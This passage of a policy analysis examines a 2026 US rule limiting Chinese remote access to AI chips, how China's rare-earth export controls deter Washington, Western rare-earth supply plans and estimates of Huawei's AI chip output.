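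The second main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says chips sent to these countries are at higher than normal risk of being diverted to China and other embargoed countries. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply.

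BIS also threatened import restrictions or tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion. It gave chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a designer in a restricted country is not meant for a data centre, and it formally repealed the Biden-era rule on worldwide chip licensing.

### What the threshold means in chips

The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H200. It has less memory but the same computing speed, and so the same TPP of about 15,800. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

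| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | about 5,070 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |

A Chinese start-up that rents 200 H100s to adapt an existing model is unaffected. A large developer would exceed the limit quickly, since several Chinese companies each had about 10,000 H200s inside China by early November 2026. BIS set the limit in TPP, so the permitted number of chips falls as chips get faster.

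An operator might have two sites in Brazil, each renting 500 H100s to the same Chinese company. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. The operator needs a licence only if the sites are linked, because it then has to add them together, for a total of 15.8 million.

A Chinese company could get around the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, for a total of 7,000, without any of the ten crossing the threshold. Splitting up the chips would make it much harder to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. It would matter far less for running a finished model, since each user's request can go to a different site. The rule is therefore better suited to slowing Chinese training than to limiting how widely Chinese companies can offer models they have already trained.

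### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, following an executive order.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

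The Treasury wrote the remote-access rule. The 2025 affiliates rule came from the Commerce Department, surprised the Treasury, and lasted six weeks before Bessent traded it away. The remote-access rule can't be dismissed as a mistake by officials who weren't following the talks with China, as the affiliates rule could be, because Bessent leads those talks. His department wrote the rule knowing how much American factories depended on Chinese magnets and that the truce would run out in January.

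But Treasury authorship could also mean that officials who expected to negotiate with He Lifeng designed a control they thought Beijing would tolerate, or one they could later soften in return for concessions. The 90-day period, the case-by-case licences and the recommender exemption are consistent with either aim.

### Smuggling, Congress and the timing

The administration had been preparing the rule for some time. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) notes that BIS planned to formally repeal the Biden-era rule, and to tighten export controls in line with the president's AI policy, by the end of September 2026. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials might show a draft to industry as early as September. Xi visited Washington that month, which may be why no rule appeared, though government rules are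 often late for routine reasons.

By November a scandal had made further delay politically damaging. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a computing company based in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, a business that the new rule restricts. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Bessent then said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed.

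Trump's comment on the dispute is some of the best evidence of deterrence. According to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), he suggested that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood "both sides of it". Presidents rarely say in public that fear of another country's reaction may have held up the enforcement of American law. However, Trump didn't mention rare earths, and the Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account, saying that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

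The pressure on Lutnick affected the timing. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported a few days before publication that the rule could help the department answer its critics. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), described the department as "scrambling to show it is cracking down" after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling.

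Congress was also pushing for tighter controls. The House of Representatives had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Senators had proposed letting Congress review licences for AI chips sold to China, requiring the Commerce Department to track such chips, and compelling allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, so the administration could expect hostile questions about chips from January. If the administration had not written its own rule, Congress might well have written a stricter one that the Treasury could not adjust during talks with China.

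Under the condition for deterrence set out earlier, the scandal and the elections raised the benefit of acting without changing the harm a rare earth cut-off would do. They help explain why Washington could hold back for a year and then act within days of a summit, even if it feared Chinese retaliation as much as before.

### Beijing's response and the Shenzhen summit

MOFCOM made its conditional threat of countermeasures the day after BIS issued the rule. Its spokesperson also said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and asked Washington to return to consultation. In making the threat, the spokesperson didn't set a deadline, mention rare earths, or specify what Washington would have to do to avoid countermeasures.

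Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting two days later, on the day the rule took effect. Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and Trump told him that while the two of them were in charge "we are never going to have a problem". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they talked for an hour and that Trump wanted China to "do more for our farmers". George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that progress was easier to show on farm trade than on AI and chips.

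The two presidents also met jointly with Vladimir Putin. The meeting produced a declaration on nuclear risks and other matters, but no agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The remote-access rule stayed in force, and China did not withdraw its threat.

MOFCOM then took a conciliatory step. On 24 November it extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban was due to return three days later. Officials could have retaliated simply by letting it return, which would have been a fitting reply because gallium and germanium are used in chips. By early December, Beijing had announced no countermeasure to the rule.

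China could still be retaliating quietly by slowing down licences. That would be hard to detect because deliveries were already short. In September, two months before the rule, American officials complained that China was supplying smaller amounts of rare earths than it had promised, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). A further fall in December would be weak evidence of retaliation unless it was large.

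### How well deterrence explains the year

China's threat to withhold rare earths probably restrained Washington, though it did not amount to a veto. Washington still imposed a serious compute control, aimed mainly at China, just before a summit. But that was its only major control in a year, whereas it had listed 264 Chinese organisations in 2024 and had more listings approved and waiting. There were also no new Entity List additions, the Pentagon list was withdrawn, and other measures were shelved. A general wish for good relations might explain this restraint, but Trump wanted good relations partly because of what China could withhold.

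Perhaps the threat deters only some kinds of measure. Levin's version of the American promise covered new export controls aimed specifically at Chinese entities, and on a narrow reading every measure of 2026 is consistent with it. The Pentagon's list names Chinese companies but is not an export control, and neither is the ban on DeepSeek in government offices. The remote-access rule is an export control but names no Chinese company, and most of those who need licences are suppliers and data centre operators outside China. Additions to the Entity List, which are export controls that name Chinese companies, stopped.

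This distinction fits the cases, but it is usually possible to find one that separates a handful of cases after the fact. Two other explanations fit nearly as well. Washington may have avoided whatever would hurt Chinese companies most, with the remote-access rule as the one exception, or it may have acted whenever domestic pressure was strong enough. Beijing also shows no sign of accepting the distinction. MOFCOM said that the remote-access rule violated the leaders' understanding, and an exemption that only Washington recognises won't protect it from retaliation.

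The third possibility is that China is saving its response for January. The October 2025 rules return on 10 January unless MOFCOM extends their suspension again. By then Trump and Xi will probably have met once more, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The public can comment on the remote-access rule until 19 January, and existing data centres don't need licences until 17 February, so much of the damage to Chinese companies would come after the 10 January deadline. China can ask for changes to the rule while they would still help, and withhold its agreement to another extension until it gets them. In *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), Scott Kennedy of CSIS said that the main issue was what it would take to extend the truce beyond January, and that the talks might run right up to the deadline.

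The gallium extension is consistent with this, because it lasts only until 27 January. It is equally consistent with Beijing having decided that the rule was tolerable. Chinese officials had themselves been limiting imports of American chips, and may not much mind if Chinese developers lose access to those chips abroad and have to buy from Huawei.

So far, the record best fits partial deterrence. Fear of Chinese retaliation and the wish for a calm summit season seem to have kept Washington from most new controls for about a year. Strong domestic pressure then outweighed those concerns for one control, the remote-access rule, which may be better described as delayed than deterred. The Biden-era rule would have covered rented computing power in 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it that May and promised a replacement. The replacement took 18 months, during which Chinese companies could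 rent as many American chips as they could find. Opposition from industry and allied governments also explains some of that delay.

Events in January should distinguish between these explanations better than anything in 2026 has. If MOFCOM extends its suspensions and BIS enforces the rule as written, Washington overestimated the danger, at least for controls of this kind. If BIS lengthens the 90-day period, raises the threshold or grants licences freely around the time of an extension, China will have gained a concession similar to the affiliates deal without a suspension of the rule.

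## Which side is reducing its dependence faster

The two countries' restraint over the past year can last only while each needs what the other sells, and neither is close to doing without it. The United States could meet most of its own demand for the lighter magnet metals by the early 2030s, but it will probably need Chinese dysprosium and terbium for longer. Chinese companies already buy few American AI chips, but they can't make nearly as much computing power themselves.

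### Planned output outside China

Countries outside China use about 40,000 tonnes a year of the four main magnet rare earths (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium), according to the full IEA report on the Sprott website. The IEA expects this demand to grow by half by 2035, which would bring it to about 60,000 tonnes. The table compares demand in 2035 with the output planned for that year from existing and announced projects. The last column shows the result if a quarter of that output comes too late.

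| Stage | Planned output in 2035 (tonnes) | Share of demand | Shortfall (tonnes) | Share if a quarter is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | just over 50,000 | 83% | 10,000 | 63% |
| Separation and refining | under 40,000 | 67% | 20,000 | 50% |
| Metal, alloys and magnets | about 18,000 | 30% | 42,000 | 23% |

Even if every company keeps to its plans, the gap will remain at every stage in 2035. The magnet gap will be larger in tonnes than it is now, because demand is growing by about 2,000 tonnes a year and planned output by at most 1,800. Closing the gap would require projects that nobody has announced, and new mines take about eight years on average. If companies announced enough projects at the start of 2027, the gap could close around 2035, or around 2038 with a three-year delay.

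The United States looks much better placed on its own. Mining Weekly's *US set to narrow its rare earth gap* (2025), a Reuters analysis of IEA data, projected that the country would meet about 95 percent of its demand from domestic sources by 2030. It might meet the rest a year later, or around 2034 if everything ran three years late. But the analysis adds up the four elements by weight, and most of that weight is neodymium and praseodymium.

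Estimates of magnet capacity also differ. The consultancy Adamas Intelligence expects plants outside China and Japan to be able to make 70,000 tonnes of magnets a year by 2030, according to *West scrambles to fill heavy rare earth gap as China rivalry deepens*. Rare earths make up roughly 30 percent of a magnet's weight, so those magnets would contain about 21,000 tonnes of them. That is more than the IEA's figure, which is for 2035 and includes Japan. The Adamas estimate may be higher partly because it counts what factories could make, whether or not they can get the metal.

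China exported 57,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2025. If Adamas is right, plants outside China could in theory replace nearly all of those exports by about 2030.

### Government stakes and price guarantees

The IEA estimates that meeting rare earth demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, nearly half of it in refining. Governments could afford that, since advanced economies committed around $65 billion of public money to critical minerals of all kinds in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023. However, the IEA notes that they have paid out considerably less.

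Running costs are a harder problem. Refining critical minerals outside the dominant country costs about 50 percent more on average, and building the plant can cost more than twice as much. A new refinery could therefore open on time and still lose its customers to cheaper Chinese suppliers. Price guarantees are meant to prevent this. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials, which runs the only major American rare earth mine, at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. The Pentagon pays the difference when the market price is lower.

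The Pentagon also invested $400 million in MP Materials. In June 2026 USA Rare Earth, a newer producer, confirmed $1.6 billion in Commerce Department funding, according to a Bloomberg report in Treasury & Risk. Both companies say they have largely stopped buying Chinese equipment and materials, so the export bans China imposed on them that month were mostly symbolic. In November MP Materials reported an adjusted quarterly profit that surprised analysts (Lazenby, 2026, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*).

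Lynas, an Australian company with a refinery in Malaysia, is the other large producer outside China. S&P Global reports that it has promised Japan up to 7,200 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium a year until 2038.

The G7 countries agreed in June 2026 to buy less than 60 percent of their imported rare earths and magnets from any single outside country by 2030. The goal is modest because a G7 country could meet it and still get more than half its imports from China. Suddenly losing half its magnets would stop many factories.

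### The slower problem of heavy rare earths

Manufacturers add dysprosium and terbium, two heavy rare earths, to magnets so that the magnets keep their strength when hot. China's April 2025 controls cover both elements, but not neodymium or praseodymium. China therefore still requires licences for the materials that will take longest to replace.

Mining Weekly reports that the West will still rely on China for 91 percent of its heavy rare earths in 2030. In a forecast that covers only mining, the commodity consultancy CRU expects mines outside China to supply 29 percent of the heavy rare earths that carmakers and wind turbine manufacturers outside China will use in 2035. The magnet plants in Adamas's forecast would need 1,650 tonnes of dysprosium oxide a year, and many of them might have to buy it from China. If so, Beijing could stop a new American magnet factory by refusing an export licence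 for the oxide.

Mines in Myanmar produced over 40 percent of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, but they send their ore to China for refining. The most promising alternative is Serra Verde, a Brazilian mine whose ore is rich in both elements. It has $565 million in financing from the US government and aims to raise its total rare earth output from 5,000 to 6,500 tonnes a year. USA Rare Earth has agreed to buy it. Lynas also produces heavy rare earths, but it has promised to make three-quarters of that output available to Japanese customers, which leaves little for American ones.

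In the first half of 2026, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA. A price difference that large should attract new refiners. It also gives carmakers a reason to make their motors in China.

### Stockpiles and substitutes

A stockpile would help sooner than a mine. The IEA estimates that it would cost around $200 million a year, net, to run a stockpile covering a year of exposed imports for all countries outside China. That would give governments a year to negotiate before factories ran short.

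Existing stocks are much smaller and uneven. In January 2026 Camba wrote that the American defence stockpile could supply selected weapons manufacturers for several months, and that Hyundai and Kia held about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid cars. Governments that want to stockpile heavy rare earths would have to buy most of them from China, but MOFCOM asks who will use the material and can refuse to license sales that look like stockpiling.

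Manufacturers can also reduce their need for rare earths by using less heavy rare earth in each magnet, replacing one element with another, or designing motors without rare earths. Japan used such methods after its dispute with China, and its total rare earth demand is now 30 percent lower than in 2010, when the dispute took place.

Swapping one rare earth for another offers less protection. After April 2025, many magnet makers began replacing the restricted elements with holmium, according to the full IEA report. MOFCOM then put holmium on its October control list. That control is among those due to return in January.

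### How many AI chips China makes

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the most detailed recent estimate of output at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. It puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, about a quarter of Nvidia's. Each Huawei chip has roughly one-seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power in total. Measured in equivalents of the older H100, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 chips and Nvidia's at 23 million. Across Epoch's range of estimates, Huawei's output is at most 6 percent of Nvidia's.

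Other estimates are hard to compare directly. According to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, JPMorgan expected in 2025 that Chinese factories would make 800,000 to 850,000 large dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei in 2026. That is little more than half of Epoch's number, but JPMorgan left out foreign-made silicon. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese competitor, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Adding Cambricon's chips would not change the comparison with Nvidia much.

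Epoch worked out its total from the memory available to Huawei.

| Huawei chip | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

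The 240,000 figure may be too high. According to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume in late November 2026, and Huawei had not named the supplier of the memory it was shipping. Without those 240,000 chips, Epoch's total would fall to about 1.26 million.

### The limits set by machines and memory

Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which adds cost and produces more faulty chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030, which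 is consistent with Natalucci and Rebucci's estimate.

For now, memory supply limits Huawei's AI chip output more than factory capacity does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated in 2025 that China's advanced chip factories could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else, but Huawei can't use that many without enough memory. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, has reportedly delayed one generation of high-bandwidth memory to the second half of 2026 (Mujtaba, *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*).

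Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its 2028 output would equal about 1 million H100s. That is barely more than in 2026, when it still had stocks of foreign memory to use, and about 1 percent of what Nvidia will make in 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could reach the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s by 2030, still less than a fifth of Nvidia's 2028 output.

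These comparisons use theoretical computing power. Huawei does somewhat better in memory speed, which matters more for running trained models, and by that measure its 2028 output would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's. It also makes up for weaker chips by connecting thousands of them into one system. But the software for Huawei's Ascend chips is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but had to go back to Nvidia's.

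China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, aims to bring key technologies and supply chains under Chinese control. It also aims to reduce dependence on foreign software and aerospace technology, according to Kelly and Hirson. Epoch forecasts that China will still be well behind in AI chips when the plan ends. Huawei expects to match the performance of the best 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, the year after the plan ends and three years after TSMC plans to mass-produce them, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei targets 1.4-nanometer chip performance by 2031* (2026).

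### How fast each cut-off hurts

A magnet shortage hurts manufacturers quickly, as carmakers found in the spring of 2025, and a wider cut-off could do far more damage. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October 2025 rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion in the United States. These figures are the sales value of every product that would be affected if China refused the licences, so a real cut-off would probably do less direct damage, especially if companies had stocks. Servers for data centres account for about 15 percent of the American figure, so a rare earth cut-off could also slow AI development in the United States.

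A chip cut-off works much more slowly because the chips a company already owns keep running. Suppose a Chinese developer and an American competitor each have 10,000 chips. The Chinese company can't buy any more, while the American one doubles its stock every year. After one year the American company has twice as much computing power as the Chinese one, and after three years it has eight times as much.

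Stockpiling has delayed the effect of US restrictions on high-bandwidth memory. Before the December 2024 restrictions took effect, Chinese companies had built up more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, so the restrictions would take more than a year to have their full effect, whereas China's magnet licences stopped some factories in about two months.

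This difference helps Beijing in a short confrontation. Closed car factories put immediate pressure on an American president, while Chinese leaders can ration chips and wait. The difference also makes new compute controls less attractive to a president, because they risk an immediate magnet shortage while much of their benefit would come under a successor.

### Does using a chokepoint weaken it?

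Since April 2025, China's use of its rare earth controls has changed where governments invest. According to *New rare earth supply falls short of rising global demand*, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts expect rare earth producers to attract $10 billion of public funding in 2026. They expect China's market share in neodymium and praseodymium to drop by 21 percentage points by 2030, but they still expect shortages.

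Changes in production are weaker evidence. Rare earth refining became slightly less concentrated in China in 2025, which the IEA attributes to new American projects and higher output in Malaysia. But refineries take years to build, so most of that capacity must have been planned or under construction before China announced its controls. Private investment has not surged either. Total investment in critical minerals fell by 9 percent in 2025, mainly because companies spent less on battery metals.

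The 2010 dispute is a reason not to expect too much from efforts to replace Chinese supply. Japan found other suppliers, but China still came to dominate magnet production, and Japan's share of the strongest type fell from nearly half in 2005 to around 5 percent in 2024. After China lifted its restrictions, most buyers went back to the cheapest supplier. Camba's claim that a rare earth ban undermines itself therefore depends on governments continuing to pay for alternatives after supplies recover. The ten-year price guarantee for MP Materials makes a repeat less likely, at least for neodymium and praseodymium.

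American export controls and Beijing's own limits on imports both helped create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. In 2024 Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 Huawei's Eric Xu was saying Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China. Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

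Chinese chipmakers hold a large share of their home market, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over them in performance per chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027. Four years of controls have removed much of the leverage Washington had from selling chips to China, because Chinese companies are learning to manage without US chips. Washington has kept much more of its leverage from chipmaking machines and advanced memory.

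The United States is therefore likely to end part of its dependence first. Bessent's target of 18 to 24 months would fall between April and October 2027, too early even for neodymium and praseodymium under the published plans. By the early 2030s the United States may no longer need China for those two metals, while China will probably still lack the machines to make chips as good as the best American-designed ones. But until American manufacturers also have another source of dysprosium and terbium, China can stop their factories by withholding a few hundred tonnes of metal.
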